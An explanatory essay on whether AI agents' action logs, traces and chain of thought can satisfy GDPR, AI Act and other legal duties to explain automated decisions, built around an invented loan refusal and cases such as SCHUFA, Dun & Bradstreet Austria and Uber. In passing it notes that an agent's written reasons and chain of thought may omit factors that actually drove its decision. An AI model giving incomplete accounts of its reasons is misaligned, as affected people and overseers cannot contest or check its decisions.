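# Whether AI agents' action logs can satisfy legal duties to explain automated decisions

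## AI agents, the records they leave, and what it means to explain a decision

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and data that carries out a task in several steps with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which only replies, an agent can look up a file, run a calculation, send a message or change a database entry, and it chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. When the task ends in a decision about a person, such as a loan, a job or a medical treatment, the law often entitles that person to an explanation. The organisation usually holds a detailed record of what the agent did. Whether that record can serve as the explanation, or be used to produce one, depends on what it contains and what the particular law requires.

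The problem is likely to grow. In its *Tech futures* report on agentic AI, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists a larger volume of automated decisions among the risks of AI agents. The ICO also holds organisations responsible for the data protection compliance of any agent they develop, deploy or build into their systems.

### One run, from request to outcome

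Definitions of an AI agent differ mostly in how much independence they require. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts by calling tools or other agents, observes the results and revises its plan. It keeps acting and revising until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition, and people check it far less often than it acts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter definition to the 30 products it catalogues. To be included, a system must work with minimal oversight, pursue complex goals (in practice, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions), change its environment as well as read from it, and adapt to new tasks.

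A lending agent built for one job might fail the last of these criteria. That would make no difference to the applicant and little under EU law. The EU's AI Act has no legal category for agents, as Syed and colleagues point out. Its duties depend on a system's purpose, field of use and risk class, and on who supplies and runs it.

The following loan application is invented, and its figures stay the same wherever it reappears. The applicant has a net income of €2,400 a month and already pays €620 a month on existing debts. The new loan would add an instalment of €310. Payments would then take

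(620 + 310) ÷ 2,400 = 38.75%

of income. Under the lender's policy the agent approves applications up to 35% (€840 a month for this applicant), refuses those above 40% (€960), and uses its judgement in between. At €930 this application falls in the band of judgement, €90 above the lower line and €30 below the upper one.

The lender's software sends the agent the application and instructs it to make a decision. The agent requests the credit file, which lists the existing debt payments, and verifies the income. It then retrieves the lending policy and reads a note on the file about a gap in the applicant's employment. It refuses the loan, and its written reasons mention only the payment ratio.

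Those reasons are accurate but incomplete. The ratio is 38.75%, which is why the agent had discretion to refuse. But the policy allows either outcome at that ratio, so the figure alone cannot explain the refusal. The agent may have refused because the ratio was too close to 40%, because of the employment gap, or because of both together, and anyone who wants to know which has to check the record.

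### What the record holds

The record of a run like this has three layers, and people in the field use the words for them loosely.

The *action log* is the time-stamped list of what the agent did: its tool calls, their inputs and outputs, the messages it sent, and the results. The *trace* is a fuller record of the same run, which adds the prompts, the retrieved documents, the model's outputs and any reasoning text. This reasoning text, which the model writes before it answers or acts, is called the *chain of thought*. It is part of the trace where the organisation has it, but it raises enough problems of its own to need separate treatment.

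| Layer | What it holds for the refused loan | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action log | The credit file request and its result, the income check, the policy lookup, the opening of the note, the refusal, each with its time | Which of these results affected the refusal |
| Trace | All of the above, plus the instruction to the agent, the policy wording it retrieved, the text of the note and the model's outputs | How the model weighed the ratio against the note |
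| Chain of thought | The passage giving the payment ratio as the ground for refusal | Whether the note also counted |

An action log is good evidence of what happened and in what order, but order is a poor guide to which actions depended on which data. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentTrails* that developers typically store agent runs as chronological logs, and that this format obscures these dependencies. In the loan run, the refusal comes after the agent opened the note, but it also comes after the income check, and nobody would infer from that order alone that a verified income caused the refusal.

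A trace narrows the uncertainty because it preserves content as well as events. A reviewer can read the note to see whether it was damaging or trivial, and can check that the agent retrieved the current policy and not last year's. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, uses "agent traces" in much this sense, and includes retrieval queries, memory operations and messages between agents. Its most useful contribution here is to separate what happened during a run, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supports that outcome. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and so can a false item in an agent's memory. Likewise, the employment note may have influenced the decision even if nothing in the policy makes an employment gap a ground for refusal. An ordinary trace would include both the note and the policy without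 showing what part each played.

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, say a trace should include the relevant state of the world at each decision point, the options the agent considered, the one it took and why, and the observed results. They concede that it is hard to say in advance which information is relevant or how detailed the record should be. Their list better suits programs that compare plans explicitly, since these can store the plans they rejected. A language model leaves a list of options only if it writes one out, and then the list is part of the chain of thought.

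Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, took one worked example from each of six existing trace formats, including Amazon's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and checked seven properties of a decision that a later investigator might want to recover. The action was fully recoverable in all six examples. The policy behind it was recoverable in three, and the model's own deliberation in none. Because the examples were handmade demonstration files, the counts point to likely gaps but do not measure what real deployments record. The pattern still matches the loan case, where the refusal is easy to establish, the rule behind it is harder, and the weighing is hardest.

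The chain of thought is the only layer written as reasons, so it seems the natural place to look for that weighing. However, it may not report what determined the output, and the organisation may never see it in full, because some vendors show only a *reasoning summary*, a shortened version. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025, 10 offered detailed action traces with visible reasoning and 6 offered summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces.

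### Keeping records and giving reasons

Legal duties about automated decisions come in two kinds that organisations often confuse. A record-keeping duty requires an organisation to keep material that a supervisor can use to check how a system behaved. A duty to give reasons requires it to tell the affected person why they received that decision.

Cranefield and Oren trace two meanings of "account", a record and a justification, through earlier scholarship on public accountability. State auditors in ancient Greece and Egypt checked, against clear standards, that stewards had kept true and accurate accounts. Elected officials in Athens had to justify their conduct before a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. A complete ledger would not have satisfied the assembly, which wanted a justification it could argue with.

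The AI Act requires both record-keeping and explanation, but in separate articles. According to the *Article 12* entry in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, high-risk AI systems must be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The article lists three uses for these logs: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, supporting monitoring after the system reaches the market, and letting the organisation using the system monitor its operation. It does not list explaining a decision to the person affected. That duty is in Article 86, which does not mention logs. Under the Commission's *Article 86* entry, people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of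 the decision.

An *explanation* is an account given to the affected person that lets them understand and contest the decision. A log detailed enough for a supervisor can be a poor explanation for an applicant. The supervisor has investigative powers, specialist staff and time, and wants the fullest possible record because a missing entry may be the one that matters. The applicant has only a refusal letter. Cranefield and Oren consider giving the recipient the entire trace to analyse, but think it highly unlikely that a human recipient would have the capability, resources and attention to do so. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from an engineering perspective in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*. Raw traces mix actions and tool outputs with call identifiers, intermediate states and other technical data, and are often too long and complex for non-technical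 readers. Most existing software for analysing them is designed for developers looking for faults.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) treat accountability as a procedure in which someone must answer to a forum that can question, judge and require a correction. A log may be evidence in that procedure, but an operator can hold a complete log while the affected person has no notice of the action and no way to get it corrected. They examined 63 public papers, product documents and governance texts about agents for signs of each element of accountability. They found clear signs of records of what an agent did in 37 of them, and of a way for users or affected people to challenge an action in only one. They chose the sample for its technical detail and could see only what the documents disclosed, so some of the missing channels may exist out of public view. Still, the size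 of the gap suggests that builders have put more effort into recording actions than into letting people challenge them.

They list four things an affected outsider may need: the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a way to get it corrected. That may be enough for a wrongly cancelled booking, but someone refused a loan also needs the reason, because without it they cannot tell what to correct.

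### A good score and a refusal

A person can receive information about an automated decision and still not learn the reason for it. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency later gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. According to the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) ruling, the information she received showed very good credit standing. It did not explain how that score led to the refusal, and the Austrian court hearing her case saw clear signs that the information did not match the facts.

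The agency had used a scoring system, not a language model agent, and had disclosed much less than a full log. But the ruling suggests that a full log would not have been enough either. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step in the automated decision meets that standard. The Court reasoned that the right to an explanation exists so that people can express their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

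Suppose the lender in the invented case sends the applicant the whole trace. The applicant finds a ratio of 38.75%, a policy that permits both approval and refusal at that level, a note about an employment gap, and a refusal. If the ratio decided the matter, the applicant should ask for a smaller instalment or pay down a debt. If the note decided it, they should explain the gap, or dispute the note if it is wrong. The trace contains every fact the agent used, but the applicant cannot work out from it which response to try. The written reasons point to the ratio and may be right, but the applicant cannot check them.

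Syed and colleagues expect that compliance for multi-step agents will depend more on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting the chain of thought as an explanation. That seems correct for a supervisor checking whether the agent used the right income figure and policy. It is less clear for the applicant, because even a perfect reconstruction would not show what role the employment note played. Anyone who has to build or judge such a record therefore has to work out which parts satisfy which duty, and what the organisation must add where no part does.

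## Deciding which agent decisions must be explained

An agent makes many small choices during a task, and the law requires an explanation for few of them. In the EU, whether a decision must be explained depends mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts certain automated decisions about people. The right to an explanation that the Court of Justice set out in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* comes from Article 15, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of the decisions that Article 22 covers. A lender using an agent therefore has to classify a decision before it can tell what explanation it must give the applicant. It should do so before the agent starts work, because it cannot record a run that has already finished.

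### The Article 22 test

Article 22 applies only to decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and that either have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court of Justice reads the word broadly, but it does not cover everything an agent does. When the lending agent requests the credit file, it processes personal data, and other parts of the GDPR govern that step. The agent settles nothing about the applicant until it refuses the application.

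"Solely" means that no human played a meaningful part. Nobody at the invented lender looked at the application between the request and the refusal, so the condition holds. Real cases are often harder because a person is usually involved somewhere in the process.

A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or legal status, such as the end of a contract or the loss of a state benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment that involves no human. The refusal in the invented example matches the first exactly. Article 22 also covers favourable decisions. An automated approval creates a contract, which is a legal effect, so the lender needs a lawful ground for its approvals too, even though applicants rarely ask for an explanation of one.

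A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless an exception applies. Article 22 phrases this as a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, but the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (December 2023) that it is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person doesn't object.

The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. A lender would usually rely on the contract exception, and must then show that the automated decision is necessary. In guidelines adopted jointly in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities interpret necessity strictly. Automation is not necessary if other effective and less intrusive means would achieve the same goal, but the authorities accept that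 the volume of data can make routine human involvement impractical. A lender with thousands of applications a day could fairly argue this, but the argument is weak for a lender with a few dozen applications and clerks who already know how to assess them. Consent is hard to rely on because it must be free, and an applicant with no other route to a loan has little freedom to refuse.

Article 22(4) bars decisions based on health data and other sensitive categories unless the person has explicitly consented or a law serving a substantial public interest allows it, with safeguards in either case. This matters more for agents than for older scoring systems, which take in a fixed set of fields. The lending agent reads free text, so it could receive health data that nobody had planned for. If the note on the file attributed the employment gap to an illness, the contract exception alone would not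 cover a refusal based on that information. The lender would need to know whether the refusal depended on the note, which the trace does not show.

A decision that is lawful under an exception still carries duties. When the lender relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to offer at least human intervention, a chance for the applicant to give their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. The applicant keeps the right to an explanation under Article 15 whichever exception applies.

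### Which step is the decision

The test assumes that someone can identify the decision, which is harder when several agents, or both agents and staff, are involved. The leading authority is *SCHUFA*, a case about a German credit agency of that name, which sells scores estimating how likely people are to repay. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

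The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would owe no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

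Suppose the lender now splits the work between two agents. One assesses the application and recommends refusal to the other, which writes and sends the letter. No human takes part, so Article 22 applies whichever agent's step the lender calls the decision. The choice still matters for record-keeping, because the grounds for refusal arose in the assessing agent's run. A lender that kept only the trace of the agent that sent the letter would have the outcome without the reasons. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and call for a record with one entry for each handoff between agents. That is good advice for record-keeping, but the categories are their own working terms and do not match the legal ones, since a recommendation can be the decision after *SCHUFA*.

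Suppose the assessing agent sends its recommendation to a clerk for confirmation. If the clerk confirms nearly everything, the agent's recommendation is in substance the decision. Article 22 does not apply if the clerk reads the file and reaches a view, because the clerk then makes the decision. *SCHUFA* concerned two separate organisations, so extending it to a handoff inside one lender is an inference. The 2018 guidelines support much the same conclusion, since they disregard token human oversight.

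In a third variation, the assessing agent belongs to an outside supplier. If the supplier decides why and how to use the applicant's data, it is a controller and may owe the explanation directly, as SCHUFA did. If it only acts on the lender's instructions, the lender remains the controller and owes the explanation. Because the run took place on someone else's computers, the lender would need a contractual right to the trace.

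In all these arrangements, it helps to work backwards from the outcome to the last point at which a different result was realistically possible. That point can come early, as when a recruitment agent reads 400 applications and passes ten to a recruiter. The agent has decided the other 390, because no human saw them. An employer that logged only the recruiter's choices would have no record of most of the decisions it had to explain.

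### What makes human involvement meaningful

The Court gave no percentage for "draws strongly", and the GDPR does not specify how much a human must do. The 2018 guidelines require oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, controllers should also record how much humans are involved, and at what stage, in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing.

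Newer laws are more explicit about human involvement. In the UK, the test in Article 22A is whether a human was meaningfully involved in taking the decision, and anyone applying it must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Under California's rules on automated decision-making, the reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. These conditions do not bind a European lender, but they are the most usable checklist in any of these laws, and they agree with the European guidelines.

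The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied such criteria in April 2023 in a case against Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers asked for information about how Uber had decided. Uber argued that the decisions were not solely automated because its specialist staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it, noting that Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had and had not spoken to the drivers before acting. The court considered the human contribution little more than symbolic. Article 22 therefore applied, and Uber owed the drivers information about the logic of the decisions.

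Uber lost that point for lack of proof. The GDPR requires controllers to demonstrate their compliance, so an organisation that says a human made a decision needs records to support that claim.

Suppose the clerk's screen showed "refuse, payment ratio 38.75%" above a confirm button, and the log records that the clerk pressed it eleven seconds after the case opened. The policy leaves this case to judgement, but the clerk could not have exercised any, because the screen did not show the note about the employment gap or anything else that might have changed the decision. The log proves that a human was present and, read properly, that the involvement was not meaningful.

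A log that could prove the opposite would need to show several things:

- what the reviewer saw, meaning the actual content of the screen and not just the case number, and which documents they opened;
- when they opened the case and when they decided;
- what authority they had, including whether they could approve the loan alone or needed a manager's signature to depart from the recommendation;
- what they decided and, in their own words, why.

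Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A very short review suggests that the clerk did not consider the case properly, but a long one proves little, because the clerk may have left the file open while doing something else. The share of recommendations that clerks overturn is informative across many cases, but a low share could mean either that clerks approve recommendations without checking them or that the agent is usually right. A lender can learn more by mixing in some recommendations that it knows to be wrong and counting how many the clerks catch. Clerks also need the authority to overturn the agent in practice, not only on paper. If they must write a page of justification each time they disagree and nothing when they agree, they will tend to agree.

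A human who reviews the file before the refusal goes out can take the decision outside Article 22. If the review happens only afterwards, because the applicant complained, it provides the safeguard that Article 22(3) requires, but the original decision remains solely automated. Organisations that cite their appeals process as proof of human involvement are confusing this safeguard with review before the decision.

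### The fine against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 over its treatment of drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the AP found breaches of Article 22 and of Article 13, which requires controllers to tell people about automated decision-making when collecting their data. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and passed to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

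The AP found that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French regulator that worked on the case with the AP, explains that these decisions were automated because there was a "complete absence of human intervention". They were significant because a driver with a blocked account cannot take rides or earn. The Amsterdam appeal had depended on whether staff were involved enough, but in this case the AP found that they were not involved at all.

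Uber disputes part of this. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling) reports that Uber told Reuters its fraud suspensions were usually brief and it had never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, saying that 126 drivers in Europe were deactivated over low ratings in 2021. In *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, Gore-Langton (2026) reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts by automated means alone. This suggests that it once did, though the wording may only be the reporter's paraphrase. Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment.

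According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, an appeal would test whether software alone removed low-rated drivers. The answer depends on whether the log for each permanent deactivation shows a person opening the case and making the decision. Neither side had published the full decision when the fine became public, so outsiders could not see what evidence the AP relied on. The European Data Protection Board says the conduct lasted from 2018 to 2022, while The Next Web and Gore-Langton say 2020 to 2022.

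Under the AP's reasoning, a temporary block can be a significant decision if the person loses income while it lasts. An agent that freezes an account "pending review" may therefore already have made a decision that needs a lawful ground and an explanation. The timing of human review also matters. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, quotes the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that the decisions should have been "looked at first by a human being". Uber's current policies include human review and a way for drivers to dispute suspensions, but they would meet her objection only if the review comes before the suspension.

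The fine reflects Uber's size more than the number of drivers affected. Rijo puts the fine at about 1.85% of the company's 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion, against a legal maximum of 4%. The AP has not published how many drivers were affected.

### Other laws with different triggers

Several other general laws require explanations of automated decisions, and they do not all use the Article 22 test. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The EU has Article 86 of the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive, which protects people who work through apps such as Uber's. California has regulations under its consumer privacy law, and Colorado has SB 26-189, which replaced the state's 2024 AI law.

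| Law | Decisions that trigger it | What the person can get | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with a legal or similarly significant effect | Human intervention, a say, a way to contest; an explanation under Article 15 | May 2018 |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Significant, with no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention, a way to contest | 5 February 2026 |
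| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of certain high-risk systems, with a significant effect the person considers harmful | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on its wording, but disputable |
| Platform Work Directive | Taken or supported by an automated system, about a platform worker | An explanation, written reasons for serious decisions, human review | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
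| California | Significant, where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Notice before use, an opt-out with exceptions, information on the logic and outcome | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Consequential, where automated technology materially influences the outcome | Notice, a plain account after an adverse outcome, correction of data, a route to human review | 1 January 2027 |

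The laws differ mainly in how they treat human involvement, so adding a reviewer is not a reliable way to avoid explaining a decision. Meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the GDPR, UK and California rules, but not outside Article 86, the Platform Work Directive or the Colorado law, which also cover systems that only contribute to a decision. If the lender's clerk starts reading every file properly, Article 22 no longer applies, but Article 86 still does, because the AI Act lists systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk.

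The UK's new articles are more permissive than the GDPR. They generally allow significant automated decisions if the safeguards are in place, but keep a restriction close to the old one for decisions that use sensitive data. A UK lender would not need to show that automation was necessary for the loan contract. It would still have to inform the applicant about the decision and let them challenge it, so it would need much the same records. The government can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a review process that is adequate now may need to change.

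It is unclear whether Article 86 of the AI Act already applies. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those duties are in Chapter III, while Article 86 is among the remedies in Chapter IX. If the postponement reaches only Chapter III, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But Chapter III also contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a lender could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. The literal reading also has an odd result, because the duty to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system is in Chapter III too, so an applicant might already have a right to an explanation but no right to be told that such a system was used. A careful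 lender would answer requests for explanations now.

Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An applicant refused without human review would normally use the GDPR, so Article 86 is most useful where a human decided with the system's help.

The Platform Work Directive goes further than the others, but only for platform workers. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, so the deactivations in the Uber case would be unlawful whatever exception the company claimed. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. A worker who asks for a review must get a reasoned written reply within two weeks, which is a short time to reconstruct an agent's run if nobody planned for it.

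The American laws apply to decisions in fields such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. California's consumer privacy law exempts much of the data covered by federal financial privacy law, so most of a California lender's duties to explain come from credit law. Colorado's law applies when a system materially influences a decision. This test is broader than the GDPR's, and an agent that drafts a recommendation for a human who reviews it carefully could meet it.

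### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal is not yet law and is separate from the similarly named amendment to the AI Act. The new text would no longer phrase the rule as a right, and would instead allow significant decisions based solely on automated processing only where one of the three existing exceptions applies. This change matters less than it seems to, because the Court already treats Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions.

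The change to the contract exception matters more. Under the Commission's text, automation could be necessary for a contract even if the decision could be taken in some other way. The aim is legal certainty, according to recital 38 of the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft from the body in which member states' governments negotiate EU laws. The recital says that a controller is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could make it, but that the controller should choose the less intrusive solution where several automated ones are equally effective.

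There is a good argument for this. A human could take almost any decision about a contract, so if that possibility were enough to defeat necessity, the exception would cover almost nothing. The argument against it is that the 2018 guidelines require the lender to consider any less intrusive method, including having a clerk decide, while the recital has it compare only automated systems. A small lender with capable staff could then claim that automation is necessary, which it probably could not do under the guidelines.

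European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties organisations, opposed the change. Its *The Digital Omnibus* describes Article 22 as a key safeguard against harmful automated decisions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the change from the Council's February draft.

Part of it came back in April. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from the member state chairing the negotiations, says that the new draft keeps the prohibition and its "rights-based nature", but uses recital 38 to say that a controller relying on the contract exception need not show that only an automated process could take the decision. Barczentewicz (2026), who wants deeper reform, complains in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council trims the statute and expands the recitals, leaving more power of interpretation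 with the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. The complaint is about the whole package, but it fits Article 22 well, because a recital guides interpretation without having the force of an article. A regulator attached to the 2018 guidelines would therefore have some room to keep applying them.

The fourth draft left both Article 22 and the recital unchanged, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June. Governments then failed to approve a negotiating position before the summer, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* reports that the file passed to the incoming Irish presidency. The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October in its *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position may well keep June's wording on Article 22, but anyone planning around the change would need to check the adopted text. The European Parliament must also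 agree before any change becomes law, and until then the present Article 22 applies.

The outcome of the dispute matters less for record-keeping than it might seem. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision. It also creates a new exemption from the Article 13 duty to inform people, but controllers that make Article 22 decisions cannot use it. If the contract exception becomes easier to use, lenders will be able to automate more refusals, but they will still have to explain each one.

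## What a GDPR explanation must contain

Courts and regulators have assembled the requirements for explaining an automated decision from four articles and a recital of the GDPR, which does not list them in one place. For years, legal scholars disagreed about whether the regulation gave people a right to an explanation at all. The answer affects record-keeping, because an organisation needs a record of the particular run to tell an applicant why it refused them, but not to describe how its system works in general.

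### Four articles and a recital

Under Articles 13, 14 and 15, an organisation that makes decisions covered by Article 22 must tell people that it does so, and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data from somewhere else, as the lender does with the credit file. Under both, the organisation must provide the information without waiting for a request. Article 15 lets the person ask for the same information at any time, including after a decision.

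Recital 71 includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" in its list of safeguards for automated decisions, but a recital cannot create a duty on its own. Article 22(3), which also lists safeguards, does not mention an explanation.

### The dispute among scholars

*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) distinguishes explaining how a system functions from explaining why it reached a specific decision. It argues that the duties in Articles 13 and 14 arise before any decision exists, so the information can only concern the system. It reads Article 15 the same way because that article uses the same words and "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. It also notes that the European Parliament wanted an explanation among the binding safeguards, but the final text moved it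 to the recital, a change the paper treats as deliberate. On this view, the GDPR gives only a right to general information about the system, so the invented lender could publish a page about its lending policy and owe the refused applicant little more.

Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it. That person needs it to exercise their other rights, including the right to contest, so Selbst and Powles proposed a functional test under which information is sufficient if it makes this possible. They also doubted that explaining the system could be separated from explaining the decision, because someone who knows exactly how a deterministic system works, and which data went into it, can work out why it produced a given result.

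Their second argument holds for a scorecard with fixed points, but not for the lending agent. Nobody can derive the agent's refusal from a general description of a language model and a list of what it read, so describing the system does not explain the decision. The functional argument does not depend on the technology and is the stronger of the two.

*Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (Malgieri and Comandé, 2017) reaches a similar result by reading the regulation's articles together. It argues for "legibility", meaning that a person can see and understand both the data and the logic. Its proposed test for controllers covers how an organisation built an algorithm and how it uses the algorithm in practice. Examining that use already requires something close to a record of individual decisions.

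In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) doubted that a right to an explanation would help people much even if it existed, because most people lack the time and expertise to pursue one, and an explanation of a single decision rarely reveals that a system treats a whole group worse than others. They warned of a "transparency fallacy" and put more hope in duties that fall on organisations whether or not anyone complains, such as impact assessments and certification. Action logs suit that approach rather well because an auditor, unlike an applicant, can compare logs from thousands of decisions.

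### What regulators and the Amsterdam court required

The 2018 guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities (WP251, first published as a draft in October 2017) contain some support for both sides of the debate over whether the GDPR requires explanations of individual decisions. The authorities wrote that controllers should find simple ways to tell people the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it. Controllers need not disclose the full algorithm, but the information must be comprehensive enough for the person to understand the reasons for the decision. On Article 15, however, the authorities wrote that the controller should describe the envisaged consequences "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". They asked for general information on the factors considered and their weight "on an aggregate level", meaning across all decisions.

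In one of their examples, a lender uses a credit score to refuse a loan. The lender should give the main characteristics it considered, their source and their relevance. These might be details from the application form, past conduct of the account including arrears, and public records of fraud or insolvency. It should also say that it regularly tests its scoring methods for fairness, and tell applicants whom to contact if they want the decision reconsidered. The invented lender could do all this with a standard paragraph listing income, existing debts and employment history. Every applicant would receive the same paragraph, so none would learn whether a note on their file had affected the decision.

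The Amsterdam Court of Appeal used these guidelines in April 2023 in two cases where drivers sought the logic behind automated decisions at Uber and Ola, a competing ride-hailing company. It decided them on the same day as the case on Uber's deactivations. The court ordered Uber to explain how its systems allocated rides and set fares, and Ola to explain its use of earnings profiles and of scores estimating the probability of driver fraud. The companies had to disclose the factors and their relative weight, but not the algorithms. The court was not persuaded by their argument that this would reveal trade secrets.

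In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully with the deactivation ruling. Aggregate weights, however, do not fully explain an individual decision. A driver who knows that cancellations generally count for more than ratings does not know which of them mattered on the day the work stopped.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

A phone company refused the customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract, and she was later told that her credit was very good. She had already won once in Austria before her case reached the EU Court of Justice. The Austrian data protection authority had ordered the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, to explain its logic. The agency challenged the order, citing trade secrecy, but in October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that it had neither given CK meaningful information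 nor adequately justified withholding it. That judgment became final, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce it, refused to act because it thought the agency had already told her enough. CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to determine exactly what the agency should hand over.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
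- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the agency had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to provide scores, including other people's, calculated under the same rule in the six months before and six months after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether Article 15 required this level of detail, whether the information had to let CK contest the decision effectively, and whether she had to be able to verify that the decision was based on what the agency told her. It also asked what should happen when the answer contained trade secrets or other people's data.

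The Court started with the word "meaningful". Some language versions of the GDPR use a word closer to "useful" or "relevant", others use one closer to "important", and the German and English words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other. Because the purpose of the right is to let people contest the decision, the Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The Court agreed on this with its adviser, Richard de la Tour (2024), in *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour*.

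The court held in paragraph 66 that the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to obtain a specific result, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Explaining what was "actually applied" is the difficult part when an agent makes the decision, because the lending policy records the procedure the lender wanted the agent to follow, which may differ from what the agent did.

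In paragraph 59, the Court held that complex formulas and step-by-step descriptions cannot take the place of an explanation. An action log is a step-by-step description. The Court did not forbid controllers to send such material along with an explanation, and an applicant with a lawyer or a technically minded friend might want it.

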